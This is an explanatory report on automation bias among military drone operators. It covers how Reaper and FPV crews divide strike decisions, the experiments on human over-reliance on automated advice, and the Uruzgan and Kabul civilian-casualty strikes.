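# Automation bias among military drone operators: how crews, training and workflow affect judgement

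## What drone operators do and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. For a military drone operator, the aid is usually software that labels objects in a video picture, plans a route or steers the aircraft. Trusting it too much can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, but an operator who trusts it too little may reject a correct identification and rely on a worse guess.

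The problem is now a practical one because armed forces use such software in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer identifications or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Ukrainian forces query battlefield sensor data through systems such as Delta and Kropyva. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to bring information to senior commanders in minutes, which used to take hours or days. How much software does for a drone operator depends on the drone and on who else is in the crew.

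### Four working arrangements

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies over a data link. The U.S. Air Force uses the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, mainly to collect intelligence and secondarily to strike targets. It can carry up to eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a remote crew of two: a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the weapons. The 919th Special Operations Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, adds a mission coordinator when a mission requires one. A separate team at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing over a line-of-sight link, and the crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. That crew can view infrared, colour and monochrome video as separate streams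 or fused into one picture.

FPV (first-person-view) drones are far smaller and cheaper. The pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera and often flies the drone, with an explosive charge attached, straight into the target. Crews also use FPV drones for reconnaissance and to drop munitions, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research group that follows the fighting in Ukraine. Russian and Ukrainian forces both began flying them in late 2022, and they are now common within 15 to 20 kilometres of the front line.

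The pilot who wears the headset works as part of a team. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a section commander in Ukraine's 22nd Mechanized Brigade described a basic team of pilot, spotter and technician. Resilience Media, an outlet that covers the defence industry, gives a team size of three to six people, including a security detail. Job titles vary too. The "spotters" in Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) are munitions specialists. RSI Europe, a company that trains FPV teams and so has an interest in large, well-trained teams, treats the navigator as the central figure, who watches a second video feed from a reconnaissance drone and guides the pilot to the target using landmarks such as a tree or the corner of a building. The company says the pilot may never see the target directly. The Philadelphia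 Inquirer (2025), which has no such interest, likewise describes a pilot who works from other drones' video with a navigator's help.

The third arrangement uses a semi-autonomous drone, which performs some steps itself after a person has set the task or target. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last stretch. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, notes that terminal guidance modules let pilots of any skill level designate a target, and that some drones with a lock-on function keep going towards it after the communication link has failed. The operator therefore makes the last decision earlier than in manual flight and may be unable to reverse it. The Cove also reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation confirmed in May 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used more autonomous FPV drones,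 which are launched from carrier platforms and identify, select and engage targets themselves. With these drones, no operator accepts or rejects an identification at the moment of the strike.

One operator may supervise several drones. The number that one operator or crew handles at the same time is called the span of control. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The battalion in the ministry's account uses the system for cargo. The ministry credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month, but does not say how many drones or crews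 were involved. Strike units are also starting to assign several drones to one pilot. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a single pilot to a raid of five bomber drones to save manpower.

One argument for automation is that it saves manpower. RSI Europe says that, until drone swarm technology matures, six FPV drones need six complete teams and extra coordination above them. Resilience Media, citing Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports just over 5,000 newly trained drone operators in a year, 437 of whom received the highest certification. However, replacing people with software also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

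### Which parts of the work the software does

An older and still influential scale would rank these arrangements in ten levels from manual to autonomous, on the assumption that every gain in automation reduces human control. A single ranking hides much of what matters to the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who no longer searches the video, for example, now has to check the software's search.

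| Arrangement | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper crew on a satellite link | Crew points the sensors; software can fuse the images | Crew, in some units with an AI decision-support system | People | Crew flies and holds the laser on the target; the missile steers itself to the laser spot |
| FPV team near the front | Pilot's camera and a second drone's video | Navigator and pilot, by eye | People | Pilot, by hand, up to impact |
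| Operator with terminal guidance | As for the FPV team | Operator identifies the target; software keeps track of it in the picture | Operator selects the target | Software flies the last stretch |
| One operator, several cargo drones | Software keeps track of each drone's position | Software works out routes and possible collisions | Operator marks the area; software picks the routes | Software flies; operator takes over in the final minutes |

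Automation bias requires an automated output that a person could have checked. An FPV team that finds its target by eye and flies by hand has very little automated output to rely on, and a pilot who trusts the navigator's directions is trusting a colleague. Removing software would not restore good judgement, because such teams still make terrible mistakes. The Cove cites United Nations findings from 2025 that FPV operators, with a direct camera view of their targets, struck people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances. The journal attributes this partly to stress, poor images and the lack of a second trained person to confirm the target, though the UN thought that some of the attacks may have been deliberate.

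Software at the analysis stage deserves the most suspicion because operators see its output before they choose a target. A coloured box around a truck, for example, already presents a conclusion about the truck. Terminal guidance software takes over after the choice, and the operator has to notice whether it is still following the selected object or has switched to something beside it. Attention is also a problem when one operator has five drones, because while the feed from one fills the screen, the other four get no human attention unless the interface alerts the operator.

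### Automation bias, its two errors and its opposite

According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), people with automation bias watch both the system and the task less closely and give the software more responsibility than it was designed to handle. In severe cases, they trust the software over evidence in front of them. Parasuraman and Riley called this kind of over-reliance "misuse" of automation and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

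Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice from an automated aid. For example, the software labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher and the operator asks for a strike. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice or act on something because the aid gave no alert. For example, the software correctly labels a rocket launcher but draws no box around the family sheltering behind it, and the operator, who has come to look only at boxes, doesn't see them. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because there was no alert for anyone to accept or refuse.

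Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated aid's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue against treating algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposite ends of a single scale of trust. Someone who trusts every output cannot also be averse to the software, but being free of automation bias does not make a person averse, and a measure that reduces one tendency may not change the other.

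Operators should aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on an aid only as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. This is difficult because software that performs well on vehicles in the open may do badly under trees or in snow, and an average accuracy figure from a test range doesn't show the difference.

Relying on an aid is therefore not a fault in itself. An operator who follows an aid that is right nine times in ten will sometimes make a mistake by doing so, and the mistake alone does not prove bias. A pattern would be better evidence, such as accepting labels as readily where the software is poor as where it is good, or skipping available checks that would take two seconds.

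### When the operator and the aid disagree

In a hypothetical case, an operator is watching video of a road from a reconnaissance drone when a truck with a covered bed comes into view. The operator judges it to be civilian, but the software then labels it military. The operator can switch to the software's label or keep the first judgement, and either could be correct.

| | The truck is civilian, so the advice is wrong | The truck is military, so the advice is right |
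|---|---|---|
| **Operator switches to "military"** | Following wrong advice (commission error): the crew strikes a delivery driver | Following right advice (correct use): the crew stops an ammunition run that the operator would have let pass |
| **Operator stays with "civilian"** | Rejecting wrong advice (correct rejection): the driver carries on unharmed | Rejecting right advice (algorithm aversion): the ammunition reaches the guns |

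Kahn and colleagues scored the same four outcomes in a survey experiment in which 236 West Point cadets and a comparison group of 702 young members of the public identified aircraft with the help of advice. They labelled every case of following wrong advice "automation bias" and every case of rejecting right advice "algorithm aversion". These labels describe results and give little evidence of how participants were reasoning. The "automation bias" label is more defensible because the researchers scored only easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer from the picture.

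In the truck example, the operator sees the same thing in all four cases, a covered truck and a label that contradicts the first impression. Whether the operator should switch to the software's label depends on accuracy figures that are not on the screen. If, on an open road, the operator alone classifies 80 trucks in 100 correctly and the software 90, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26 trucks in every 100. The software will be right about 18 of those. If the software classifies only 60 in 100 correctly in a forest and, for simplicity, the operator still manages 80, they will disagree about 44 trucks, and the software will be right about only 12. An operator who always switches will therefore do badly in the forest. Calibrated trust would mean accepting the software's label on the open road and waiting for a better picture in the forest.

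In practice, the operator's mistakes and the software's are usually related. Smoke that hides a truck from the operator also hides it from the software, so agreement between them can be weaker evidence than it seems.

The consequences also depend on whether the operator or the software judges the truck to be military. If the operator does and the software correctly labels it civilian, rejecting the software's advice kills the driver. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had already correctly identified as civilian. A rule such as "when in doubt, overrule the machine" therefore does not reliably protect civilians.

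The table has no cell for omission errors, because when an aid gives no alert or advice, the operator has nothing to disagree with. The cadet experiment could not measure them for much the same reason.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Armed forces and governments often respond to worries about automation by requiring human oversight. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Both terms describe a procedure, specifying who acts and when.

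Neither phrase describes how well the person judged. Two operators could both switch to "military" and approve the strike on the truck, one after comparing the wheels and the cover with a second video feed, the other after seeing only the coloured box. Both would be in the loop, and their approvals would look the same in the log.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues for this reason that the phrase creates a false sense of security. She also argues that required human control can itself cause accidents when it adds to the load on a person under stress. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy wants its pilots to keep their hands off the stick and, in the words of the flight manual, to "remain out of the loop" while they monitor the launch, because the flight computer sets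 the aircraft's angle more reliably than an elite pilot can. The example shows that human control is not always safer, but it applies only partly to drone strikes. A catapult launch is much the same physical problem every time, and the Navy can measure how well the computer solves it, whereas nobody has a comparable record for covered trucks on a particular forest road.

The Cove defends approval steps as friction that armies add on purpose, because people under stress who look at flat, compressed images make mistakes. The approval it describes comes from a qualified observer who confirms the target before anyone else releases a weapon. This is reasonably compatible with Kahn's complaint, which is about the mere presence of a person in front of a machine. An approval step can catch a wrong label if the approver has information that did not come from the software and the time to use it. Kahn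 and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2024 study that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors, and they put their hopes in matching the human and technical safeguards to each other.

Kahn notes that US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording at least makes human judgement the goal, but it leaves commanders to work out what level is appropriate for a given drone and task.

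### Confirmation bias and orders to rely

Two other things can produce the same wrong strike, and neither is automation bias.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and reading evidence so that it fits what one already believes, and it can occur without any software. A crew that expects fighters on a road after a briefing may see a rifle in every long object. When an operator and an aid disagree, automation bias pushes the operator towards the aid's answer, while confirmation bias pushes the operator to keep the first judgement. Some of what researchers count as algorithm aversion may therefore have nothing to do with algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that their design could not separate the cadets' distrust of the software from confidence in their own first answers. They did, however, attribute some of the advice to a human analyst and some to an AI algorithm. If people follow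 both equally, they are deferring to advice in general.

The biases can also occur in sequence. Once the operator has accepted the label "military", they may look for evidence that confirms it and see a tarpaulin as camouflage netting.

Operators may also rely on software because they are ordered to. If a unit's checklist requires the operator to treat any label above a set confidence score as a valid identification, an operator with private doubts about the truck may still approve the strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute such an error to the senior officers who set the procedure, and do not count it as an individual's automation bias. In their 2024 study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the term more broadly. They treat organisations as one of three sources of automation bias, alongside users and technical design, and compare the Army's Patriot missile units with the Navy's Aegis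 ships to show how policy can build the bias in. An order to rely on software may be sound, as on the carrier deck, or reckless, depending on how accurate the software is and whether anyone has measured its accuracy. The narrower usage is more helpful for drone crews because it directs attention to the officer who wrote the checklist and has to change it. Training operators to be more sceptical will do little if the checklist forbids them to act on their doubts.

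## How a drone crew divides a strike decision

Several people contribute to a drone strike, and each works from a different part of the evidence. In the case of the covered truck, suppose a Reaper is circling above the road and soldiers some distance away want to know whether the truck is military before anyone fires.

### Who sees what in a Reaper crew

Three people work in the control station: a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. The pilot, a commissioned officer, releases weapons when authorised (Sixta Rinehart, *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, 2026). Some sensor operators join the Air Force at 17, straight from high school, and nobody can predict whom they will sit beside on a given day. According to Clausen's Air Force article *Flying the RPA mission*, the mission intelligence coordinator gives the pilot and sensor operator information about threats,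 weather and terrain.

When the Air Force first flew armed Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, over Afghanistan, it put image analysts in the second seat. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force works to instill ‘warrior culture’ in drone crews* describes how senior officers later decided they wanted someone there who would help fly the aircraft and strike targets. Until then, sensor operators had trained for nine months to interpret video and satellite pictures, but they had no time to use this skill in flight. The Air Force moved image analysis to other stations. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it put the people best trained to interpret the images in a different building from the person who releases the weapon.

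Those analysts now watch the live video remotely. Clausen writes that when they zoom in, they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. Forces News reports in *The Reaper drone and the analyst* that in Britain's Royal Air Force, which also flies Reapers, the analyst determines the target and tells the decision-makers. The analyst it interviewed describes the picture on the ground to a senior commander, which is a heavy responsibility for someone early in their career.

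The commander who approves the strike may not see the truck. Officers in a command post complete a long series of checklists before authorising an attack, and rely on reports from drone crews, ground commanders and intelligence analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). A joint terminal attack controller, who is trained to direct air attacks and posted with the ground unit or at a nearby command post, relays messages between the crew and the ground commander.

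Clausen does not explain who may call off a strike, but this can be partly inferred from what each person controls. The pilot can hold fire, and the commander can withhold approval. The sensor operator can move the targeting laser off the truck, which works even after launch because the missile follows the laser spot. The coordinator and the remote analysts have no control over the weapon, so their objections can stop a strike only if the pilot, sensor operator or commander acts on them.

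### Who sees what in an FPV team

In a Ukrainian FPV team, the navigator usually knows the most about the target truck. RSI Europe describes the navigator as the team leader, who receives target data from a tactical operations centre (a command post that collects reports and assigns targets) and turns it into directions. The pilot may never see the truck directly, and does not have to be the most experienced member or keep track of the wider situation.

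The munitions specialist has a smaller part in the decision. The specialist mounts the explosive charge before take-off and works from the same position as the pilot, so the pilot can concentrate on flying. At the Ukrainian regiment that Euromaidan Press covered, specialists start with no experience and train for two weeks in types of munition and how to handle them safely. Given that training, there is little reason to count the specialist as a second judge of the target.

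| Person | Sees | Tells the others | Can stop the strike by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper pilot | Video, flight instruments, messages | What the crew believes it sees | Holding fire |
| Reaper sensor operator | Close-up video | What the camera shows | Moving the laser off the target |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Incoming intelligence | Threats, weather, terrain | Objecting |
| Remote image analysts | Live video | Their reading of it | Objecting |
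| Approving commander | Reports, sometimes video | Approval or refusal | Withholding approval |
| FPV navigator | The drone's video, often a second drone's video, target data | Directions to the pilot | Calling the pilot off |
| FPV pilot | The drone's own video | What appears in the goggles | Steering away before impact |
| FPV munitions specialist | The drone and its charge | Whether the drone is ready | Not arming it before take-off |

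The last column follows from what each person handles. Written orders may grant more power than that, or punish someone for using it.

An FPV pilot can physically abort until the last moment but has the least information on which to base a refusal. The navigator has both the better view and the authority. This makes the team quick, but nobody except the navigator is well placed to contradict a wrong identification.

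### Where machine output enters

Clausen describes a Reaper mission in which people make every identification. If a unit adds an AI decision-support system, its labels will probably go first to the people who analyse the images, either remote analysts or staff in the command post. By the time a label reaches the cockpit, it may look like a colleague's opinion, and any automation bias would be the analyst's. For example, the software might give a truck a 70 per cent chance of being military, the analyst might type "military truck", and the pilot would have no way to tell that the identification came from software.

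An FPV team may use machine output both at the start of a strike, when the operations centre draws target data from battlefield software such as Delta, and at the end, when terminal guidance flies the last stretch. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, and found that Ukrainian and Russian forces had responded to jamming in two ways. They gave some FPV drones autonomous terminal guidance and controlled others through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The choice affects the strike decision because a pilot who has lost the radio link can no longer turn the drone away if the driver of a targeted truck comes into view, while a pilot using a cable still can.

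Molloy also reports that drones supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. The people in the chain may therefore be looking at the same kind of picture, and sometimes the same feed.

### What a second checker adds

Armies, airlines and power stations commonly add people because they expect more people to do more checking. This expectation is sound if the checkers are independent. Suppose software wrongly labels 100 civilian trucks as military. A checker who misses 20 per cent of errors lets 20 of those labels through. If a second checker with the same miss rate examines those 20 independently, 4 get past both.

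If the second checker accepts whatever the first has passed, all 20 errors remain. Most real cases probably fall in between. A second checker who properly examines half of the 20 misses 2 of those 10 and lets the other 10 through, so 12 remain. In general, if the second checker examines a share *c* of what the first has passed, the two together miss 0.2 × (1 − 0.8*c*) of the errors.

If ten of the trucks would look military to anybody who watched that video, two checkers will pass all ten, however hard they work. Adding checkers also blocks more correct strikes. If each checker wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct labels and either can stop a strike, two independent checkers will block 19 correct strikes in 100, where one would have blocked 10.

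### Experiments with pairs and individuals

Psychologists have tested whether a second person reduces automation errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response, but the researchers had programmed it to miss six events and give six wrong instructions. They told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the student acting as pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems.

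On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Working in a pair made no significant difference to either. If partners had checked independently, commission errors should have fallen visibly. Someone who follows 3.25 of six wrong instructions errs 54 per cent of the time, so two such people, each able to correct the other, would both follow only about 1.8 of the six. The multiplication problems may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the result, though a real second crew member usually has other work too. A screen prompt to verify the aid's instructions did not help either. Explicit teaching about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but left omission errors unchanged. Skitka et al. (2000) published the comparison of crews and individuals, *Automation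 bias and errors*, in a journal of aviation psychology.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also ran a companion study, published in 2001, with pilots in a NASA flight simulator. Automation errors persisted in these crews too. The study is closer to military aviation than the student experiment, but it is weaker evidence on whether the second pilot helped, because it tested only two-person crews and so could not compare them with pilots flying alone.

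In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how often people checked an automated system's diagnoses. The 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, where one of their tasks was to check each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some worked alone. Others knew that a partner behind a partition shared responsibility for the same checks. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs together checked 125, counting any diagnosis that either partner had checked, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

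These figures allow a rough comparison with the calculation above. Solo workers left 22 per cent of the diagnoses unchecked. Two people who each checked as much as a solo worker, and did so independently, would have left about 5 per cent unchecked, but the pairs left 13 per cent. The pairs fell short because each partner checked less, skipping 41 per cent of the diagnoses. If partners had skipped diagnoses at random, both would have skipped about 17 per cent, so they were not simply skipping the same ones.

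Psychologists call this drop in individual effort social loafing. The experiment is limited as evidence about errors because the automated system never failed and the partners could not talk. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two further experiments on a similar task in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as solo workers, and pairs outperformed people working alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing. Drone units could try debriefs that review who noticed what, although none of these studies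 tested a drone crew.

A machine can also take the place of the first checker. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) summarises an experiment in which people inspected boards for defects. On five occasions where the two groups could be compared, people teamed with a robot found 3.3 defects on average, and people working alone found 4.2. An analyst who receives video on which software has already drawn boxes is in a similar position, though the analyst may look harder because a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

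Drone crews, unlike the laboratory pairs, also talk to each other and hold different ranks. Talking lets one person alert another, but it also lets the first opinion spread before anyone else has formed one. Rank may make it harder for a junior member to correct a senior one. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis on airline crews, reports that most serious airline safety events between 2000 and 2020 happened with the captain at the controls and the junior pilot monitoring. Captains might fly the harder legs themselves, so the pattern does not prove that co-pilots kept quiet. It is still a reason for concern about a control station where an officer releases the weapon and a teenager may be the one who notices something odd.

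Large teams could be worse than pairs. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studied nuclear security, in which loafing cuts individual reliability by about 15 per cent with each person added. Teams of two or three are still more reliable than a single operator, but larger ones eventually do worse, and a Reaper strike can involve many more than three people. The 15 per cent is assumed rather than measured.

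### How doubts disappeared at Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12 others. A special forces commander on the ground believed the vehicles carried insurgents coming to reinforce others near his position. The official inquiry found that the vehicles held more than 30 civilians (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010).

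A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the convoy for three and a half hours. The ground commander, seven miles away, could not see the vehicles and relied on the crew's reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, intercepted communications had described insurgents massing to attack, which gave everyone a reason to expect fighters. Someone spotted two children near the vehicles before the strike, but the crew led the commander to believe that the convoy contained only armed insurgents. The investigators concluded that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.

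A team of image screeners in Florida was also following the vehicles, and its mission commander "doubled up every position" that morning, as Geographical Imaginations' *Post-Atomic Eyes* recounts from the investigation file. But the extra screeners watched the same video, and what they noticed still had to be relayed by other people to the ground commander. Two command posts in Afghanistan should have tested the crew's account, but the investigation found that they failed to analyse the situation properly.

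Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that the attack controller with the ground unit had told the aircrew he needed positive identification before anyone could drop a weapon. This was the right safeguard, but the crew may also have taken it as a sign of which answer the soldiers were waiting for. The ground commander let the situation develop for several hours, and the investigators credited him with patience. The extra time did not help, because the reports reaching him were still wrong.

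A helicopter crew, not the Predator, launched the missiles and rockets. The crew stopped firing when it saw brightly coloured clothing that suggested women and children. It could see the victims for itself and controlled the weapons, and its doubt halted the attack after hours of relayed reports.

The inquiry, led by an Army general, called the Air Force crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged mistakes but described problems in communication, experience and decision-making among both ground and air units. This wider account seems fairer, because the inquiry also faulted the command posts, and General Stanley McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones.

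In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a Hellfire missile meant for planners of ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed as many as 10 civilians, up to seven of them children, according to the Department of War. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, ordered an investigation after reports of civilian deaths. After reviewing its findings and other agencies' analysis, he said the people killed were unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. This account gives less detail than the Uruzgan findings about how a doubt was lost between one person and the next, but it shows that a fresh review of the evidence, carried out after the strike, could overturn the identification.

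Both strikes were failures of human interpretation, and nobody has shown that either was a case of automation bias. At Uruzgan, confirmation bias fits the findings better, because the crew expected attackers and discounted signs of children. The case still matters for crews that use AI, because a confidence score could be left out of a radio message as easily as mention of the two children was.

### Whether a crew member can refuse

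Even if doubts drop out of reports, a crew member with misgivings might still prevent a bad strike by refusing to take part. The best available evidence on refusal comes from Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, a former Predator and Reaper flyer, who interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 US squadrons. All of them had killed someone with a drone's weapons. Eight said they were uncomfortable with killing, and four of those, 3.6 per cent of the 111, had opted out of a mission to avoid it. Two told their leaders, and the other two quietly adjusted the flying schedule to avoid missions where a strike was likely.

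The other four said they would carry out a strike anyway, out of duty or to avoid letting their squadron down. An Air Force psychologist also told Campo that at least ten aircrew had been removed from flying over four years because they were averse to killing.

With only four cases in 111, the true rate among similar crews could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 per cent. People who had avoided every strike could not appear in the sample, and some interviewees may have been reluctant to admit a refusal to a fellow officer. The refusals also concerned killing in general. A sensor operator may find it easier to say "I think that's a child" than "I don't want to do this", because reporting observations is part of the job.

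But some of the same pressures apply. Campo found that missions to protect friendly troops in danger produced the highest rate of emotional response of anything he examined, and that bad reactions often followed a sense of having failed those troops. A crew member who asks for another minute to look at a truck may believe that soldiers will be hurt because of the delay. Aircrew were also 7.2 times as likely to report a negative emotional response after a strike that caused, or nearly caused, unintended casualties as after their first strike. They had strong reasons to fear both waiting too long and hitting the wrong people, and little time to decide which mistake was more likely.

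The power to refuse is therefore real, but it is not a reliable safeguard. Half of the people who used it hid their refusal, and a schedule change gives a commander no reason to reconsider the mission. It only replaces the reluctant person with a colleague who may not know that anyone objected.

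## What operators do when the machine disagrees with them

An operator who sees a civilian truck and then reads the label "military" has to decide whether to accept the label. Researchers have tested similar choices on students, members of the public, officer cadets and Israeli military personnel, with conflicting results. American civilians in a simulated drone strike deferred to worthless advice more than half the time, while Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from a human officer. Both results may be right, because the experiments differ in many ways.

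### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 American undergraduates on a task about drone warfare. In each of the 12 rounds, the student first saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for either enemies or allied civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A life-sized humanoid robot, physically present for about half the students and projected on a screen for the rest, then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again, gave a new confidence rating and decided whether to fire a missile.

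The robot could not interpret the pictures, and it disagreed with the students in half of the rounds, whatever the right answer was. The students did not know this, but the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. They never learned who had been right. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed them images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

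Students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, compared with 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference. Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. In 61.9 per cent of disagreements, the student's final choice went against their first identification.

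These figures allow an estimate of which answers the students gave up. Suppose first answers were right as often in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall. In 100 such rounds, students would start with 72.1 right answers and 27.9 wrong ones. If *x* is the share of right answers they abandon and *y* the share of wrong ones, the reversals and the final right answers give two equations:

72.1*x* + 27.9*y* = 58.3

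72.1(1 − *x*) + 27.9*y* = 53.8

When the machine disagreed with them, the students abandoned an estimated 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. In every 100 disagreements, they lost about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 mistakes.

The students gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they were not following the robot blindly. Initial confidence averaged 66 among those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed and 49 among those who reversed. They seem to have had some idea of when they were guessing, but they trusted the robot too much when they were.

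How much credit an aid deserves in a disagreement depends on the person's accuracy as well as its own. If there are only two possible answers, the person is right with probability *a*, the aid with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the chance that the aid is right when they disagree is

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

When a person and an aid disagree, the aid is more likely to be right only if it is more accurate than the person. If a student is right 72.1 per cent of the time and a robot is right half the time, the robot will be right in 28 per cent of their disagreements. The students should therefore have ignored the robot whenever it disagreed with them, but they knew neither their own accuracy nor the robot's.

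The students' behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, but it is less clear that they were unreasonable. They had seen the robot's judgement only in a practice round, where the researchers had programmed it to agree with the students. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether students would have deferred as much to a person who sounded equally sure.

Holbrook and colleagues repeated the task online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. Participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the aid disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than guessing. The reversal rate was 67.9 per cent among those who worked with an animated version of the humanoid, 68.9 per cent among those who had a talking machine with no human shape, and 65.1 per cent among those whose machine displayed its verdicts in a text box. The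 text box is the closest of the three to what a drone operator would see, and people reversed their identifications almost as often with it as with the other two.

The estimate of how often people abandoned right and wrong answers cannot safely be repeated for the online group. It would imply that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's statistical model. Their first answers in rounds with disagreement may therefore have differed in accuracy from their first answers overall. The students' figures of 53 and 72 per cent are estimates that assume no such difference.

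Online participants rated the aid's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who rated the aid more highly also deferred to it more often. This suggests they deferred because they believed it was competent, not just to be polite. But they gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the aid highly because they had already followed it.

In both experiments, the aid's agreement also made people who kept their answer about 16 points more confident, although that agreement was worthless. An operator who has correctly identified a truck may therefore become too sure of it, and counting errors would not reveal this.

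Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice when it recommends harm. They say their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, and they call for tests with military personnel.

### Aircraft recognition in nine countries

Participants in the drone task could check the robot's answer only against their memory. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task in which people could look at the object while they judged it. The study surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary.

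Five practice rounds had no time limit, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation at random to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

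Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, whereas the 58 and 67 per cent published for the drone task exclude them. Across all rounds of the drone task, the students changed about 30 per cent of their answers and the online adults about 35 per cent, which is much closer to 23 per cent.

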